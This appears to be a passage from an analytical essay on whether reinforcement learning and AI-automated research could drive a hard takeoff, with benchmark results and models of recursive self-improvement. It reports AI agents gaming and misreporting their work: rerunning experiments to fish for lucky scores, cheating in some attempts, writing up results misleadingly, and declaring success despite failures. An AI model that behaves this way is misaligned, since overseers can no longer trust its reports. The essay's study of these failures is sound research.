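The direction of this argument is convincing, but the figure of a million is very uncertain. The slopes come from one company's charts of one competition, and part of the evidence for trading inference against training comes from board games. Small errors also change the estimate a lot, because it multiplies powers of ten. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, the million would fall to about 30,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

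The gains from reinforcement learning so far have been large. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from the training after pretraining. Ord attributes most of the first jump to longer reasoning. In a comparison of two Anthropic models, the one trained to reason could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, but its advantage was much smaller when both wrote answers of the same length. Longer answers add to the company's costs every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

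### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow the rest

A simpler limit on the growth of reinforcement learning is the total computing power available for training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, started from OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. The models came out four months apart. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

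Laboratories rarely publish the figures needed to say when reinforcement learning compute would catch up with total training compute. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining it. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for an early version of the model. If a laboratory's reinforcement learning compute began at a hundredth of the largest total and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about ten months, or about 15 if it began at a thousandth. After that, it could grow no faster than total compute.

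On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 16 percentage points to the AIME score. Slowing from a thousandfold increase in a year to a fourfold increase would therefore cut the yearly gain from nearly 50 points to about 10. This calculation leaves out better algorithms and more efficient chips, and a score can't rise above 100%. But it shows that much of the fast progress in 2025 could have come from a temporary rate of growth in reinforcement learning.

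Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model. The article's headline extends this to leading laboratories in general, but Cursor's disclosure covers only one model.

This limit does not seem to have slowed progress at the leading laboratories, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The laboratories may not have reached the limit yet, or better methods may have made up for it. Epoch AI raised the second possibility in 2025, and its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute.

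### New abilities or latent ones

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a pretrained model can already do, more of it will eventually stop helping, however many tasks there are. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that premise by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right.

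An invented example shows how the measured benefit of training depends on the number of tries. Before training, a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single try has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

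Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one try, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's answers to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The trained models' answers were also likely outputs of the original model. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved problems that the original could not.

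They left open whether longer training would change the outcome, and most of the replies address that question. In the ProRL project, researchers trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that the original lacked. Their own run was about six times larger, but they measured the average success rate, which can't settle this question.

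In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved in one try but lowered the share it solved in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, both shares rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries. The effect also depended on the mix of training tasks, since adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

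The trained model used fewer different strategies per question than the original model, an average of 2.7 compared with 3.2. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster search.

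Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy was new. If the original model used a strategy 5% of the time, it would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training could produce both the gains and the losses just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. The chess experiments fit this account. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead.

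Yue and colleagues therefore seem to be right about most of the short training runs that outsiders can examine, but their result doesn't set a firm limit on what more training can add. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so "already able" is a matter of degree. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. No single step is new, but for practical purposes the model has gained an ability. Training on the full task from the start would have failed, because almost every group of attempts would have contained only failures.

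This matters most for long tasks, but the best-known experiments mostly used single mathematics and programming questions. The chess results give some reason for caution, because models still struggled to find solutions more than five moves deep even after training improved the moves they considered.

### A sudden rise or a flattening one

The measured curves make a sudden general rise in capability from reinforcement learning alone look unlikely. At best, they show the same gain from each tenfold increase in spending. To make steady progress, a developer has to keep multiplying its spending by the same factor, and for progress to accelerate, that factor has to grow.

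A single skill can still improve abruptly. With a *B* of 2, the S-curve goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain over a ninefold increase in compute. If compute grows tenfold every four months, this rise takes less than four months, and an outsider who checks twice a year might see a model go from poor to excellent between checks. At fourfold growth per year, it takes about 19 months. Different skills would reach the steep part of their curves at different times, so overall capability should rise more smoothly than any single skill. The important exception for a takeoff would be a skill that improves all the others, such as AI research.

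The curves also apply only while the training method stays the same, and a better method can raise the ceiling on performance. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. On the fitted curve, no amount of extra training with the old method would have reached 61%. But gains from different improvements don't simply add up. The same change made little difference to that model once the other improvements were in place. A sudden rise in capability would need research to produce a rapid series of improvements, in methods, pretrained models or tasks, whose gains do add up.

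## Whether skill at checkable tasks becomes skill at AI research

A hard takeoff by this route would require models to do most of the research that produces those improvements. Reinforcement learning gives them practice mainly at checkable tasks. AI research includes many of these, such as making a training run faster, but it also involves decisions that no program can score at the time, such as which question to work on for the next three months. The fourth premise is that practice at checkable tasks produces enough skill at AI research as a whole.

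### Carry-over in training experiments

Skill carries over most clearly to tasks of the same type. Bai and colleagues' web agent gained about 17 points on websites that never appeared in training. The evidence for carry-over between subjects is more mixed. Training a small model on Cen and colleagues' questions from web documents raised its mathematics score by ten points but hardly changed its coding scores. Some of those documents contained mathematics and code, so the gain may not reflect carry-over from other subjects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a little programming practice seems to have contributed more to performance on a programming benchmark than a much larger set of mathematics problems did.

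All of these models were small, and leading laboratories train on much wider mixtures of tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave finished models some of the tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every one of a single researcher's tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement carried over from training on mathematics and code, and how much came from training on office work.

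Patel points to a different kind of carry-over, in which a method developed for one task works on others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many fields. But in both cases it was people who noticed that the method was general and applied it elsewhere. The examples therefore support Patel's claim that better AI methods improve AI across the board more than they support the claim that a model good at mathematics will be good at research. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editing.

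### Mathematics as a preview

Models have advanced furthest in mathematics. As Patel recounts, in 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Earlier in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although perhaps nobody had seriously attempted some of these. Later in the year, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned the result that month in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as a claimed proof, written in the language Lean and obtained via Claude, that he had not yet covered.

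Nobody knew the answers to these last problems beforehand, so models can now go beyond human experts in a subject where checking is exact. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents took part in the Navier–Stokes search, which over 88 hours comes to about a century of continuous work by a single agent. A search of that size makes sense when a program can reject wrong proofs with little computation.

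It also helps to know which approach to try, and the source of OpenAI's approach is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach, and such a choice is much harder to check than a proof.

Toby Ord argues that mathematics involves more than proof. In a passage that Patel quotes, he accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find deep new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they value many hard conjectures mainly for the theory needed to settle them. An AI laboratory mostly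 wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it will use a trick that nobody can explain. Working through one idea after another would therefore be worth much more in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's main example is the transformer. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had already identified attention, its central component, as a good way to pass information along a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. A persistent machine that had read everything might have done so. But the example also suggests that such a machine might have missed the idea too. Although it is obvious in hindsight which pieces mattered, they were available for two years and a whole field of capable people didn't combine them.

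His other evidence is stronger. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public pretraining datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. This work takes patience and has measurable results, and it seems well suited to current models.

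Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter about training language models, expects AI to speed up this kind of engineering, so that laboratories get their next models sooner, but he expects those models to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as current ones. Patel thinks that enough ordinary improvements, made quickly enough, would add up to something very different. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything AI does in laboratories today. Tests of research ability can at least show whether models are doing more than ordinary engineering.

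### Improving a score that someone else has chosen

Models do best when the goal is already expressed as a number. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well they choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who worked under the same conditions without AI advice. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

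The main measure is how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching in about 17 hours a score that took the expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

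The final scores improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months relative to the experts' scores, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on, so a slightly better score late in an attempt can correspond to a very large saving in time. Forecasting from the multiplier alone will therefore give a much faster takeoff than forecasting from the final scores.

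Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Most submissions from weak attempts were tuned versions of known recipes, while most from strong attempts combined published components in a new way. A few changed the structure of a component. None of the 540 contained a wholly new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts.

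The human experts didn't invent anything either, which makes this weaker evidence for Lambert's view than it looks. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% had a modified component. Combining known techniques is probably the best strategy with one chip and 40 hours, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This suggests that a clear target helps a lot, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The lower figure also probably understates how the model compares with the experts, who never had to work without a score.

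Models were also worse than people at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts first measured this random variation, then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) left the programming to the agents as well. The agents tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried again once it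 had a score.

The score combined results from three to five benchmarks for the same fault. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of the shares. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, so the agents had to improve all of them. They also had to avoid clear losses in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

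The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over, which again suggests that task variety matters.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had to submit their ideas untested, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, and they are right, because a person who could test 150 ideas would surely do better too.

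The experiment on research directions is more informative. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Once people have defined the problem well, their advice on where to begin may add little. But the agents' own choices were conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from published work.

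Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's score on a simulated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model therefore did a useful part of a stronger one's training, although people had selected the ten faults and supplied the audit.

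### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also has a numerical goal, but the task is to develop something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a training method that would beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the recent paper SDPO came from or had internet access.

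On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

The write-ups gave a much better impression of the work. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail without making clear that those methods contributed little or already existed. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the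 agents were meant to save.

One weakness of the design is that Owen and Bye compare the agents with SDPO, a human project known to have worked, when many don't. Suppose that one good research project in 20 produces a method this useful. Two agents exactly as capable as the people who run such projects would then have a 90% chance of both failing. So the low scores alone don't show that the agents are worse than a typical researcher. The inflated results are better evidence of that.

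By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning this. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when it had the text of the paper. So besides the difficulty of having a good idea, the models struggled to persist with one when the first experiments went badly.

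### Open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a numerical goal. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data fed into a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credits for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as a conference submission.

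The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering themselves, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

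The problems came afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data, and concluded that no such detector could exist. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

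An AI reviewer built into the system rejected every draft, and many of its objections matched the experts'. The agents needed to start again or design a better experiment, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Having a reviewer that could recognise a weak paper didn't enable them to produce a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. The original teams had spent months on the work and used far more computing power. Some of the researchers who ran the test disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the papers were so weak that a neutral reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

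Blind peer review avoids the problem of biased reviewers. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. This showed that a system could produce a complete paper of acceptable workshop quality, but it was much weaker evidence that the system could make discoveries, partly because peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If a mediocre paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, at least one of three will get in 58% of the time.

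The number of failed attempts therefore matters. Trehan and Chopra (2026), who report their failures, tried to generate four machine-learning papers with a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a new venue that required an AI as first author. The recurring problems included declaring success despite obvious failures and choosing experiments poorly, both of which also appear in the more recent tests.

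### Judging proposals in advance

A researcher also has to choose between projects before any results exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers were confident.

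Another researcher would agree on the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that choice 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

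The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models' difficulty may also come partly from what they focus on. On pairs that answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it. Still, these were the clearest cases, where experts saw a large difference in quality, and the newer models hadn't improved.

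### Why the results differ

The tests differ most in what the AI could learn while it was working, and in how far known techniques could take it.

| Test | Feedback during the work | Standard for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A reliable score, usually within ten minutes | Best expert attempt at the same task | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Chen and colleagues | A score after each 30-minute training run | Untested ideas from researchers | Better on all seven faults |
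| Owen and Bye | Noisy scores from expensive runs | A published human invention | 15% of its improvement |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Written criticism from AI reviewers | A leading conference | Two rejections |
| Baig and colleagues | None | Experts' preferences | 60% agreement, against 77% |

When scores are quick and reliable, an agent can try 150 ideas and keep the best, so it doesn't need good judgement about any single one. This is also how AI has succeeded in mathematics, and it fits reinforcement learning, which rewards models for reaching a goal that someone else has set. Models get much less practice at deciding that a goal is wrong or that an experiment was too small to support a conclusion.

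A numerical goal isn't enough, since InnovationEval had one. Its existing method was already strong, so familiar techniques could add little. The differences between methods were also small compared with the random variation between runs. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because rechecking a proof doesn't change whether it is correct. In AI research, an agent that keeps repeating an experiment will eventually get a flattering result. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by luck. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test also misjudged how much a result proved, but they made the opposite mistake and abandoned ideas after weak experiments.

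Experiments are also expensive. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn use, trying 10,000 ideas would cost about $1 million at 40 GPU-hours each, and $75 million at the 3,000 GPU-hours that InnovationEval allowed. A laboratory can afford some searches like this, but not for every question, so better judgement about what to try would save a lot of money. Models are improving at one part of that judgement, predicting results. When Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest possible error. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by late 2030.

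A laboratory can use AI agents before they can do every part of research, because people can choose the questions and leave agents to raise the scores. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, recommends this division of labour for safety research, where it would free people to think about which measures matter. How much it would speed up AI development depends on how much of the work can be divided this way. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Patel's study of pretraining data suggests that the share is large, and so does the history of reasoning models, which improved quickly on problems whose answers programs could check.

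Agents may also produce a great deal of work that looks right but isn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research depends on many judgements that are hard to supervise, so people and AI agents could both miss systematic errors and become confident that a model is safe when it isn't. A failed attempt to make a model faster shows up quickly, while a mistaken argument about how a future model will behave might go unnoticed for years. Skill at checkable tasks could therefore speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

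The fourth premise looks well supported for improving a defined score, where the best models already match or beat experts on small projects, but poorly supported for open questions. Better models may change this soon, because Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and models have improved considerably since then. But recent trends are mixed. During 2026, models became several times more efficient at choosing experiments when they could see the scores, while the newest models in Wang's rerun still did no better than chance at telling a strong proposal from a weak one.

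## The feedback loop between better models and faster research

The fifth premise is that better models speed up research enough for each improvement to arrive sooner than the last. Otherwise, models could do all of a laboratory's research without causing a hard takeoff. Progress might become five times as fast and stay at that speed, or slow down again as the easy improvements ran out.

### One turn of the loop

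Suppose AI agents do all the research and the laboratory gets no new chips. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. Agents think of changes to the training recipe and write the code for them. They also build new environments, with verifiers, for reinforcement learning.
2. They test each change by training small models with it and without it.
3. Changes that keep helping as the models get larger go into the recipe.
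4. The laboratory uses the new recipe to train a full-sized model.
5. The new model replaces the old one in step 1.

The new model can speed up the next round of research in two ways. If it is more capable, it chooses better experiments and makes fewer mistakes. If it does the same work with half the computation, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it as soon as it was trained, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first models able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

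There is some evidence that a newer model speeds up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach a result that took eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. However, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily bring the next one sooner. The next improvement may also be harder to find.

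### The arithmetic of acceleration

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but progress slows because the number of papers needed for each doubling triples.

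Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 50% more papers than the last, it takes three-quarters as long. In this model, the software would double infinitely many times within eight months.

The general rule uses a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency is proportional to (cumulative effort)^*r*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes

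2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the total time stays finite however many doublings there are. With *r* = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long and progress slows. At exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

The table shows how long different amounts of progress would take if the first doubling took one month. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months, as it was in early 2025, to a month or two.

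| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32 times as efficient) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 30 doublings (about a billion times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 years | 85 years | millions of years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 months | 2 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 months | 8.9 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

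So *r* matters much more over many doublings than over a few. Five doublings take between four and about seven months for any *r* from 0.8 to 1.2, but thirty doublings take nine months if *r* is 1.2 and most of a century if it is 0.8.

These equations model an increase in the number of researchers, but not in their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion", and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right for the benefits of automation, but the equations also leave out several obstacles, so AI could improve more slowly than they predict.

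### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For example, Forethought cites a study of many kinds of algorithm in which the median kind improved by 28% a year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of roughly 4. Forethought warns that this estimate is especially weak, and degrees are a poor measure of work on algorithms.

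The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the records of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each change improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have helped as much. It measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

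For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing relevant papers. According to Forethought, the central estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for problems such as scheduling) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All four are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 5th to 95th percentile range for computer vision, for example, was 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

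Some of these figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The loop speeds up when AI researchers take less compute to run, but the computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a model needs. The figures are still relevant because developers can use more efficient training to build a larger and more capable model, but they don't fit the equation exactly.

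Better data on language models would help most, but later estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are also split, with some above 1 and some below. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents these estimates and attributes the split to very imperfect measures of both research effort and software progress.

Forethought raises the estimates because they mostly leave out two things: improvements after pretraining, which multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities, which models gain in addition to becoming cheaper. It suggests each might double *r*, and arrives at a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in this scenario would not.

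These adjustments are judgements, and the final range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes anywhere from about three months to 85 years. Forethought considers an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely", but Epoch AI does not think the data are strong evidence for one. Epoch AI's position seems better supported, because the chess estimate is the most reliable and falls slightly short of the threshold.

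### What more labour is worth without more compute

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Ten times the labour and ten times the compute make progress ten times as fast. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes it 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Ten times the labour here means that everyone works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

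Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of 5 or 2. In this kind of formula, the exponent should roughly match labour's share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of US research and development spending. AI laboratories spend an unusually large share of their budgets on computing, so a lower exponent is probably more appropriate for them.

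Larger training runs also improve models, and Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to them. If training runs grow at their usual pace, ten times the labour makes overall progress only about 2.7 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, labour would have to be about 5.3 times as fast. For the same figure, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed 3.5, Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8, and Anthropic estimated roughly 40, about ten times the fourfold boost it had reported. In Greenblatt's formula, a factor of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast, although he intends the formula only for factors of up to about 30.

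The formula makes acceleration harder. If the workforce doubles while R&D compute stays fixed, research effort grows by a factor of only 2^0.55. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2, that factor is 1.22 instead of 0.89, so progress slows down. Progress would speed up only if *r* were above about 1.8.

This also gives a rough check on Forethought's adjustment for fixed hardware. Multiplying its earlier range of 1 to 4 by 0.55 gives 0.55 to 2.2, which is close to the 0.5 to 2 that Forethought chose by judgement. Greenblatt's formula may give too high a figure here, because it describes making workers faster, while the loop partly adds more workers.

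Forethought's main answer is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, for example, every researcher could run experiments of that size. If each doubling of efficiency halved the compute needed per experiment, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for *r* would return to 1. With *r* = 1.2, a reduction of about 35% per doubling would be enough.

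Whether costs would fall that much depends on how large the experiments need to be. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from small models benefits fully from cheaper training. But if a laboratory must test ideas on models as large as its best ones, and uses every efficiency gain to make those models larger, its experiments never get cheaper. Some evidence supports the first possibility. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

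### Hard ceilings

In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps a little. In other models, scarce compute sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. The difference between them is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A standard formula covers both cases:

speed = (0.55 × labour^*ρ* + 0.45 × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ

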